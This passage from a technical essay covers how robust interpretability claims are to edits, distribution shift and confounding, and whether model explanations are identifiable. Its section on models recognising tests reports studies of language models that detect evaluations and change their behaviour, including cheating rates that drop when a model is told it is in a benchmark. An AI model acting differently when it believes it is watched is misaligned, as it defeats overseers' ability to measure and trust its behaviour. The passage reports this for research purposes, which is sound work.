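Both radii are lower limits on a breakdown value. If a component has a radius of 6, it would take at least 7 edits to overturn the conclusion that most runs include it. The true minimum may be much higher, because the formula allows for an algorithm that changes its answer whenever its input contains one altered example. Most algorithms average over their examples, so altered examples are less likely to change their answers.

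The breakdown value of a proved circuit is the smallest pixel change that pushes its output outside the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues checked ordinary circuits for handwritten digits at several values of ε, which gives a rough distribution of breakdown values. About 46% of the circuits held at 0.005, 25% at 0.009, 19% at 0.010 and none at 0.050. More than half therefore have a breakdown value of 0.005 or less.

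The edit radius depends on the assumption that the concept dataset represents the concept. If every photograph of a ship also shows water, a channel that detects water will win nearly every vote, and the procedure will certify it as part of the ship circuit. No deletion rate can reveal this mistake, because the photographs in every subset also show water. The procedure removed the wrist channels from the watch circuit only because their votes varied from one subset to another.

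*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) provides direct evidence that this assumption can fail for language models. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They wrote the task in several sentence templates and found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely at all between groups. A concept dataset written in one group's templates could therefore yield very stable votes and still miss the other circuit entirely. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for such a task, because there are endless ways to phrase it. All the votes also use the same settings for the discovery algorithm, and *CIRCUS* (2026) reports that different settings yield different circuits.

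The pixel radius assumes that the inputs that matter lie close to the sampled ones. Two people's handwritten fours differ by far more than 0.01 in many pixels, so the region around one image contains few, if any, of the other images a model will receive. A wider region would help, but the circuit grows with it. On the runway images, raising ε from 0.001 to 0.010 increased the average proved circuit from 6.1 to 7.9 of the network's 8 filters. A circuit that size is almost the whole network, so proving that the two agree shows very little.

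### From edits to a population shift

In malware detection, an edit radius has a natural meaning because an attacker has to make the edits. Huang and colleagues compared their radius of 128 bytes with the rules of a widely used scanner and found that 83% of rule matches depended on fewer bytes. A concept dataset usually has no attacker, and the worry is instead that the examples come from a somewhat different population than the one of interest, so it helps to translate edits into a difference between populations. The translation below is an illustration, not a published result.

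Total variation is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of examples. If it is 0.05, we can draw examples in pairs, one from each distribution, so that the two are identical 95% of the time, and no other pairing does better. Two samples of 500 paired this way differ in 25 examples on average, well beyond a radius of 6. The chance that six or fewer pairs differ is about four in a million. An average of six edits in 500 corresponds to a total variation of 0.012.

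Matching is also the most favourable case. Two independent samples of 500 photographs from the same population would normally share no photographs, so turning one into the other would take 500 edits. The certificate therefore does not cover even a new dataset from the same source.

A higher deletion rate helps only up to a point. To cover a shift of size $d$ on average, a dataset of $n$ examples needs a radius of at least $nd$. The formula for the radius then limits how many examples an average run can keep:

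$$n\,(1-p_{\text{del}})<\frac{\ln 2}{d}.$$

For a shift of 0.05, the limit is 14 examples regardless of the dataset's size, so the certificate is available only when the discovery algorithm returns nearly the same result from about a dozen examples.

Large radii are sometimes achievable. With 50 photographs per class, they left almost no photographs in each run, and accuracy fell. With 1,000 per class, *Certified Circuits* reports that circuits with a radius of 59 beat ordinary ones on all five image collections, although an average run kept only ten photographs. At a total variation of 0.05, that radius would cover a matched sample about nine times in ten.

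The main image results had a radius of 1, while the shifted collections replaced every photograph. The certificate also concerns which components win the vote and does not bound the circuit's accuracy, even after an edit within the radius. Bounds for a shifted population, by contrast, address performance directly. The higher accuracy on shifted images is therefore an experimental finding about particular networks and collections. Another network or kind of shift could give a different result, as ViT-B/16 did.

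## When the deployed data differ from the test data

An edit radius limits how many examples can change before a circuit changes. Most guarantees instead concern an average, such as a model's error rate or the average precision of Merlin's features. That average is usually over the population that the test data came from, but users care about the inputs the system will receive later. An analyst can calculate how far the average could move under a shift of a given size, even if nobody has seen those inputs.

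### Proofs that take the distribution as given

A formal proof doesn't rely on a sample, so it might seem to avoid the problem. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Running a model on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy. To shorten the proofs, the researchers worked out how the models do the task. A model gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. With this explanation, they could check far fewer cases and assume the worst about whatever they had not explained.

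| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average over models | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also assume the worst about the smaller numbers | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

Each theorem bounds an average over a stated distribution, which in these experiments gives every sequence the same probability. In a typical model, the copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 6. Only one sequence in 7,000 has all four numbers at 6 or below, so this weakness barely affects the average. The 99.9% figure would be of little use to someone whose data consist entirely of small numbers.

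Gross and colleagues describe two ways to adapt their accuracy bounds to a new distribution. Their proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound accuracy on each group, so anyone who knows the new distribution can reweight the groups. The bound for the worst group covers every distribution over valid inputs, so it can be used when the new distribution is unknown. Both methods work because the researchers can list all the inputs, which nobody can do for photographs or prompts.

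Later work has tried to automate the proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, which breaks down a model's activity at many layers into a shared set of features. The errors are still too large to give a useful bound for a whole model, and the bound would again be on the loss for a particular dataset. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) combines certified bounds for individual inputs into a bound on a share of the population. Both methods still require someone to choose the relevant population.

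### Three limits on an unknown shift

Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% in testing, and its users can accept up to 10%. The largest shift under which the guarantee still holds depends on how the analyst measures the shift. The calculations below treat each input and its correct answer as a pair, so a change in the correct answers also counts as a shift.

Total variation is again the easiest measure to use. If the total variation distance between the test data and the deployed data is δ, their inputs can be paired so that only a share δ of the pairs differ. Each differing pair can change a score between 0 and 1 by at most 1, so the average score changes by at most δ. An error rate of 2% on the test data therefore stays at or below 10% in deployment if δ is at most 0.08.

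Alternatively, the analyst can assume that no input becomes more than Λ times as likely as it was in testing. The inputs that cause errors made up 2% of the test population, so they can make up at most 2% × Λ of the deployed population. The error rate therefore stays at or below 10% as long as Λ is at most 5.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a kind of average. For each deployed input, take the logarithm of how many times as likely it has become, then average over the deployed inputs. The smallest divergence that can move an error rate from $p$ to $q$ is

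$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Raising the error rate from 5% to 20% takes a shift of 0.2 ln 4 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.95), or about 0.14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If we draw $n$ inputs from the original population, the chance that at least 20% of them cause errors is at most $e^{-0.14n}$, which is less than one in a million for 100 inputs. A shift of 0.14 nats is therefore easy to notice with 100 labelled examples from the new population, but perhaps not with ten.

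| Rise in the error rate | Smallest total variation | Smallest Λ | Smallest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 0.08 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 5% to 20% | 0.15 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% to 5% | 0.05 | 50 | 0.15 |

Which guarantee looks most fragile depends on the measure. The guarantee in the last row looks weakest by total variation, because only a small share of the inputs has to change for it to fail, and strongest by Λ, because rare errors have to become many times as common to matter.

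Which bound is tighter depends on the kind of shift. Suppose one type of input goes from 0.1% of the test population to 2% of the deployed one, and everything else keeps its proportions. Total variation is 0.019 and Λ is 20, so an error rate that began at 2% is bounded by 3.9% using total variation and by 40% using Λ. If instead half of the inputs become 1.5 times as likely and the other half become half as likely, total variation is 0.25 and Λ is 1.5, and the bounds are 27% and 3%. The bound from KL divergence falls between the other two in both cases, at about 7% and 13%. All the bounds are valid, so an analyst who is willing to assume limits on several measures can use the lowest bound.

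A looser proof also tolerates a smaller shift. For the number-finding models, the proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, which could rise above 10% once Λ exceeds 2.1. Running the models on every input lowers that bound to 0.08%, which keeps the error rate within 10% up to about Λ = 125.

### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, turn KL divergence into a breakdown value for any statistic. They look for the smallest shift that would bring the statistic to zero, for instance by removing an apparent effect, and report

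$$s=\sup_{P:\,\theta(P)=0} e^{-D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)},$$

where $P_0$ is the original distribution, $P$ is the shifted one and θ is the statistic. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough. To apply it to a limit of 20% on the error rate, let θ be the error rate minus 0.20. If the error rate is 5% in testing, $s$ is $e^{-0.14}$, or about 0.87.

They suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but add that the threshold should depend on how much shift people expect. A threshold of 0.6 is very strict for error rates. If the error rate on the test data is 5%, any limit below about 38% has an s-value above 0.6, so nearly every useful guarantee would count as unstable.

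Part of the reason is that the calculation allows every kind of shift, including one that selects the inputs the model gets wrong. Gupta and Rothenhäusler therefore also define directional s-values, which let the distribution of one chosen variable change while everything else keeps its relationship to that variable. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 2% of daytime photographs and 17% of night photographs, and 20% of the test photographs were taken at night, so its average error rate is 5%. For an error limit of 10%, the ordinary s-value is 0.98. If only the share of night photographs can change, it has to rise to 53% to reach that limit, and the directional s-value is 0.76. No change in the share can bring the error rate to 20%, so for that limit the directional s-value is zero.

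However, an s-value of zero can be misleading. The researchers calculate s-values for Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have nearly the same regression line but look very different on a graph. Two of them get an s-value of zero, which suggests perfect stability. In one of these, ten of the eleven points have the same horizontal position, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. The method can only change the weights of the observed points, and no set of weights makes this slope zero, although adding a single point in a different place could.

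### Confounding as a shift in the data

These measures of shift also appear in causal inference, where the missing outcomes correspond to the deployed data. In the invented study, 60% of the treated people recovered, and the analyst wanted to know how many of the untreated would have recovered with the treatment. This requires carrying the result from one population to another. Under the marginal sensitivity model, people with the same measured characteristics may differ in their outcomes between the two groups, but no outcome can be more than Λ times as likely in one group as in the other. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) prove in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* that this limit on confounding is also a limit on the density ratio.

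The marginal sensitivity model uses a single number, Λ, to limit how much a hidden factor can change anyone's odds of treatment, and this can be too crude. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) gives an example in which the odds of treatment rise steadily with a normally distributed hidden factor. The factor matters little for most people, but a few have extreme values, so no finite Λ covers everyone and the model gives no useful answer.

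Their f-sensitivity models limit the average instead. These models apply a penalty function $f$ to the ratio of each person's odds of treatment with and without knowledge of the hidden factor, and require the average penalty to be at most ρ. The paper includes a proof that the missing outcomes then differ from the observed ones by at most ρ in the distance measure that matches $f$, which can be total variation or KL divergence. In the bell-curve example, the KL version is finite even though the odds ratio is unbounded. The paper reports a KL value of about 0.2 for a moderately strong factor, but the integral given there evaluates to about 0.4.

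In the invented study, the treatment's apparent benefit disappears at Λ = 1.5, which in this scenario corresponds to a total variation of 0.2 or a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. An analyst can report the breakdown value as Λ if the confounding might affect everyone slightly, or as an average measure such as total variation or KL divergence if it might affect a few people severely.

### Prediction intervals that carry a sensitivity parameter

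Conformal prediction adds a guaranteed margin of error to the output of any prediction model. The analyst sets some data aside, measures how far each outcome lies from its prediction, and makes the intervals around new predictions wide enough to cover about 90% of these errors. A new outcome will then fall inside its interval at least 90% of the time if it comes from the same population.

Jin, Ren and Candès extend this guarantee to confounded data. They let the weight of each set-aside person vary between two limits that depend on Λ (which they write as Γ). They then choose the least favourable weights, giving the lowest possible weight to people whose outcomes the model predicted well and the highest to everyone else. The intervals must be wide enough to reach 90% coverage even under these weights.

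In a simple case, half of all people take the treatment whatever their measured characteristics, and the analyst predicts how the untreated would have done with it. The limits on the weights are then 1/Λ and Λ. If an interval covers the $k$ smallest of $n$ errors, the method requires

$$\frac{k/\Lambda}{k/\Lambda+(n-k+1)\Lambda}\ge 0.9.$$

At Λ = 1 this is the usual rule. The table shows what share of the set-aside errors the intervals must cover at higher values of Λ. It also includes a second procedure from the same paper, which uses the density-ratio bound directly and gives narrower intervals when there is plenty of data.

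| Λ | First procedure | Second procedure, with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 95% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98% |

More robust intervals are wider. Covering the most extreme 1% of errors may make an interval too wide to use, and with only 1,000 people set aside, the first procedure gives an infinite interval once Λ exceeds about 10.5.

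The method also gives each person a breakdown value, called the Γ-value, which is the smallest amount of confounding at which the interval for that person's treatment effect includes zero. In a study of a programme meant to change students' attitudes to learning, about 20% of the students had a Γ-value above 1.05, and 7.2% had one above 2. If the confounding is no stronger than 2, the theorem guarantees that the method wrongly labels at most 10% of all students as having benefited. But the method gives only 7.2% of students that label, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out that every label is wrong. The researchers leave guarantees for a selected group to a companion paper.

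This is the closest existing template for an interpretability guarantee with its own sensitivity parameter. The user picks a value of Λ, and the theorem holds at that value. A certificate for a circuit could take the same form, limiting how much the circuit disagrees with the full model for each size of shift.

### Inputs that never appear in testing

A density ratio divides an input's probability in deployment by its probability in testing. If an input that can occur in deployment has zero probability in testing, the ratio and the KL divergence are both infinite, and a bound based on either one doesn't rule out anything.

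Rare triggers cause almost the same difficulty. Suppose a certain phrase always makes a model fail, and one in a million test inputs contains it. A test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the phrase. If one in 1,000 deployed inputs contains it, perhaps because someone has discovered it, Λ is 1,000. For a test error rate of 2%, the density-ratio bound on the deployed error rate then exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

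Total variation stays finite, and in this example it limits the rise in the error rate to 0.1 percentage points. That limit is correct, but it describes an average, and if each failure deletes a customer's data, one failure per thousand inputs may be far too many. An average guarantee has to be combined with other evidence about triggers, such as a proof covering every input or an examination of the model's internals. In an early example of such an examination, *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that features interact strongly in models with deliberately planted triggers, which might help researchers detect triggers.

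### Models that recognise a test

If a language model can detect that it is being tested, the test itself may change its behavior, and no amount of further testing of the same kind would reveal the change.

Models are fairly good at telling test transcripts from real ones. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5.

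These scores also set a minimum for the total variation distance between the two collections. For a score of $A$, the minimum is $1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$, which is about 0.53 when the score is 0.89. At that distance, the total-variation bound allows an error rate of 2% in testing to rise to 55% in use. Some of the distance comes from subject matter, since the test transcripts were mostly short questions and answers and the real ones included more coding. The true effect on behaviour could be much smaller than the bound, and Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on it.

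The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests of two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding one sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice describes the work as tentative.

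Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved or worsened the results, depending on whether that description was correct. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

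The wording of a request often affects whether open models comply. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both introductions lowered average compliance, so the difference between them was only one percentage point. Individual models could differ greatly from these averages. One model's compliance rose by 30 points when it was told that the situation was hypothetical. How well a model recognised tests was also a poor predictor of most of the other measures.

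Other results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely to misbehave in some cases. Anthropic reported that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for a newer model, Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model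 appeared to recognise the test.

The distance between two datasets does not determine how much a model's behaviour will differ between them. In peralice's experiment, the prompts with the added sentence and those without it do not overlap, so total variation is 1 and Λ is infinite for both models. Yet the sentence changed one model's cheating rate by 27 percentage points and the other's by four. It is more useful to measure the behavioural gap directly on matched prompts, as OpenAI has begun to do, and to treat the unmeasured remainder as the sensitivity parameter. If a model's error rate is 2% in testing and the limit in use is 10%, the gap can be at most eight percentage points.

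### Explanations that fit only the test data

An explanation of a model may not carry over to new data, even when the model behaves consistently. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied the common practice of replacing part of a model with something simpler and interpreting the simpler version. They trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified the numbers that determine which earlier brackets a model attends to.

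The simplified model, which kept only four dimensions, made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still matched the brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original worked on new patterns.

Another simplification made the model attend to just one earlier bracket at a time. It was faithful to the original model on both familiar and new patterns. It diverged only when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original. An analyst therefore can't assume that a simplified model gives a conservative estimate of the original's performance, or that a simplification that is faithful on one kind of unfamiliar data will be faithful on another.

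The researchers found similar gaps in code-completion models trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap involved a component that helps the model repeat a word from earlier in the code. When they simplified this component, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated-word predictions in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. Disagreement therefore rose from 25% to as much as 39%, above the 37.5% maximum that an analyst would have expected after allowing for a shift of Λ = 1.5. More deeply nested Java code produced no noticeable gap.

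Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough. A simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data, but a feature that varies little there can be essential for unfamiliar inputs. They also simplified only one component at a time in fairly small models, and suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

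## When the data allow several explanations

Friedman and colleagues studied simplified models that matched the original model on familiar inputs but sometimes failed to match it on new ones. More varied data could reveal those errors. In other cases, no data can rule out the wrong explanation. For example, three different circuits in Hadad and colleagues' toy network reproduce its output on every possible input.

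An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one consistent with both the evidence and the assumptions. Otherwise, researchers have an identified set of explanations, similar to the identified set of possible effect values in causal inference.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for explanations of networks small enough to make this feasible. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes the XOR of two inputs, A and B, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation consists of an algorithm, built from logic gates such as AND and OR, and a mapping from its intermediate results to the neurons that carry them.

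Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The team tried both. In the circuit-first search, they ran each possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 85 circuits and 45,543 readings, an average of 536 per circuit.

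The algorithm-first search tested each mapping by swapping neuron activity between inputs. Suppose a mapping assigns "A or B" to a neuron. The researchers record that neuron's activity on one input and insert it while the network processes another. If the mapping is right, the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 mappings that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

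Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

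### Which features does a model have?

Language models are too large for this kind of enumeration, but researchers can repeat an analysis with different settings and compare the results. They have done this extensively with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and some hoped that a large enough one would contain the model's true features.

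*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 Small. A feature in the 1,536-feature dictionary counted as new if no feature in the 768-feature dictionary pointed in a similar direction. By this test, 657 features, or 43%, were new. An earlier write-up of the project, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024), gives the overall share as about 35% and describes the similarity threshold as somewhat arbitrary. The new features carried extra information, since adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and a researcher who had only the smaller dictionary might have concluded that the model has no such feature.

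A larger dictionary can represent the same information with different features instead of adding what a smaller one missed. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, so describing a blue square takes two. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so the same description takes only one. Training rewards descriptions that use few features, so it favours the nine combinations even though they contain no new information. Leask and colleagues found signs of this when they trained another autoencoder on the features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany.

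These results undermine claims about "the" features of a model. A dictionary can contain a feature for Einstein even if Einstein is not one of the model's basic units, and a dictionary of a different size could contain different features.

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. In Leask and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, 94% of features had a close match in another dictionary of the same size.

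In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly all the other runs, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the activity space in each run. A claim about that region can therefore hold across runs even when a claim about any single feature in it does not.

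*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement for such methods. If two runs give incompatible lists of features, at most one list can be correct. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because the shared data could cause the same error in every run.

### Stating which explanations fit equally well

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that any claim about a model's internals should come with the estimand, the interventions used to study it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

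Joshi and colleagues' main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose researchers can predict refusals from the activity in one layer. That activity may not cause the refusals, because something in an earlier layer could influence both, much as Fisher thought a gene might influence both smoking and cancer. If changing the activity changes the refusal rate, the researchers have shown a causal effect on the prompts they tested. They still haven't shown that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because another part of the model might produce the same effect. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed.

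Extra assumptions about the data can shrink the equivalence class. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn from pairs of texts that differ in one or more unknown ways. They are trained to account for the differences in the model's activity within each pair using only a few directions. If the concepts vary in enough different ways across the pairs, a theorem guarantees that the method recovers each concept separately, though the order and scale of the directions remain undetermined. Joshi and colleagues point out that the method cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

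Suppose every pair consists of a text praising a film and a text complaining about a phone. Let (1, 0) represent a change in sentiment and (0, 1) a change in topic. The difference between the two texts is then always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on which is subtracted from which. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would explain the data perfectly, but so would (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6), or any other two directions that add up to (1, 1). The single direction (1, 1) would also work, and a method designed to use few directions would choose it. More pairs of the same kind would not rule out any of these explanations.

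An engineer who mistook (0.7, 0.4) for the sentiment direction and used it to steer the model would change the topic every time they tried to change the sentiment. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), an earlier paper by Joshi and others, shows that when a method recovers concepts only as unknown mixtures, each steering direction may change all of them. To separate the concepts, researchers need pairs for each concept in which only that concept changes.

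Researchers can check this assumption for sentiment and topic by labelling some of the pairs, but they cannot check it for concepts that nobody has thought to label.

### Claims that hold for every explanation

When economists cannot identify a single answer, they often report the identified set, which contains every answer consistent with their data and assumptions. This approach is called partial identification. Interpretability researchers could do the same with explanations, and count a claim as supported only if it is true of every explanation in the set. The analysis below is an unpublished illustration, but it uses real explanations that Méloux and colleagues list for a second XOR network.

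The algorithm-first search began with 56 formulas for XOR. Four of them fitted the network, with 12 mappings in total. The simplest formula, "A or B, but not both", has two mappings. In both, the middle neuron of the first hidden layer carries "not both", but the right neuron carries "A or B" in one mapping and the left one carries it in the other.

Méloux and colleagues also list all 24 readings of one circuit from the circuit-first search. The table shows how many explanations of each kind agree with three claims about the first hidden layer, treating a gate and its negation as the same.

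| Claim | Algorithm-first mappings (of 12) | Readings of one circuit (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| The middle neuron carries AND | 12 | 12 |
| The left neuron carries OR | 10 | 12 |
| One neuron carries AND and another carries OR | 12 | 24 |

If only the algorithm-first mappings count, the claim about the middle neuron holds and the claim about the left neuron fails. The left neuron carries OR in 10 of the 12 mappings, but this doesn't make the claim 83% likely, because the evidence provides no probabilities for the mappings.

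The claim that the middle neuron carries AND fails once the circuit readings count too. This neuron's activity is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one input is 1, and lowest when both are. A cut-off of 0.23 separates "both" from the other cases, so the neuron appears to compute AND. If the cut-off is 0.69, it separates "neither" from the other cases, and the neuron appears to compute OR. Circuit readings only have to be consistent with the neurons' activity, but mappings also have to pass the swap test, and none of the mappings that passed assigns OR to the middle neuron. Requiring the swap test therefore narrows the identified set, as an extra assumption narrows the bounds on a treatment effect. A researcher who reports that the middle neuron carries AND should mention that the claim depends on requiring the swap test.

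The third claim is true of all 36 explanations, but the network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings in total, and one of the others could be an exception.

Raw counts like these overstate how much the readings differ, because some differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of signals that never occurs. Treating such readings as the same reduces the 24 to six, which still differ on what individual neurons do.

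If a claim must hold for every explanation, one contrived explanation can defeat a sensible claim. Researchers can exclude contrived explanations, but they should state the rule they use. Méloux and colleagues found that one obvious rule, preferring the simplest explanation, still left more than one explanation.

### Searching for exceptions in language models

In a language model, researchers can only sample the identified set. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits that complete sentences containing two names. To make their sample as varied as possible, they penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, completed every test sentence correctly but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two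 random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

Twenty circuits had an average accuracy of 99.6%, but of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Those 11 connections alone gave more than 90% accuracy, and three of them alone gave 87%. No single one of the three was essential, since the full model kept at least 99.8% accuracy without it.

A weaker claim survived, that every accurate circuit the researchers found for the whole task uses at least one of the three connections. When they banned all three, their search found no accurate circuit. But the test sentences come in two word orders, and for each order separately the search found accurate circuits that use none of the three. Whether the claim is supported therefore depends on which behaviour the circuit is meant to explain.

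Bounds in causal inference allow for every possibility, so if they are wrong they are usually too wide, whereas a sampled set of circuits is almost certainly too narrow. One new circuit can refute a claim about all circuits, but no number of agreeing circuits can prove it. Chen and colleagues' penalty is useful because it helps find exceptions, which is Morgana's role in the Merlin-Arthur game. Without the penalty, the 20 circuits shared 20 connections instead of 11.

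Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

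The evidence therefore reliably supports the claim that a shared core is enough, but not the claim that rare words have their own mechanism. When the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, their tests detected the difference. But they did not specifically search for circuits with little overlap, so a search like Chen and colleagues' might find accurate circuits that avoid much of the shared core.

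### Whether a unique explanation is necessary

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a system. Physicists, for example, use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, whichever is more convenient, because the two make identical predictions even though they describe the world in different terms. Some interpretability researchers take a similar position and judge methods by their results on measurable tasks chosen to serve a larger goal. They can point to successes. Joshi and colleagues mention steering directions that make a model refuse requests, and concepts extracted from a chess program that helped grandmasters improve.

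Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if explanations that fail at the real goal would also fail the test. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and feature-based classifiers that fail on new kinds of data. With an identifiability theorem, researchers would at least know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false.

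They also accept that many tasks don't require a unique explanation. A researcher can classify inputs into two groups using features that are arbitrary linear mixtures of the true concepts. Steering requires finding the right group of dimensions, but not separating the dimensions within it. Only more precise work, such as editing a single piece of knowledge, requires recovering the individual concepts.

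The reply is most convincing when people will use an explanation in conditions they have not tested. It is weaker when they can test the tool directly under the conditions of use, because a unique explanation then adds little. Not every failure on new data is evidence of poor identification, since even a correctly identified feature can stop predicting an outcome when the population changes. A theorem that guarantees a unique explanation may also depend on data assumptions that are just as hard to check.

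A more specific test, from partial identification, is whether the remaining explanations imply different results for the intended use. In the example of films and phones, the direction (1, 1) is enough to turn praise of a film into a complaint about a phone. An engineer who wants a complaint about the film has to know which direction is sentiment, and those pairs of texts don't determine which direction that is.

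## Choosing a plausible range for an assumption

Whether a conclusion holds across the range of possibilities depends on how wide the analyst makes that range. With the invented scores used earlier, the guarantee of 0.9 precision holds as long as κ/α is at most 5. That is reassuring if κ/α is almost certainly below 2, but worthless if it could easily be 50. The breakdown value of 5 doesn't show how large κ/α is likely to be. In causal inference, analysts usually start from the factors they measured and add what they know about the field. Some then turn the result into a probability.

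### Measured factors as a yardstick

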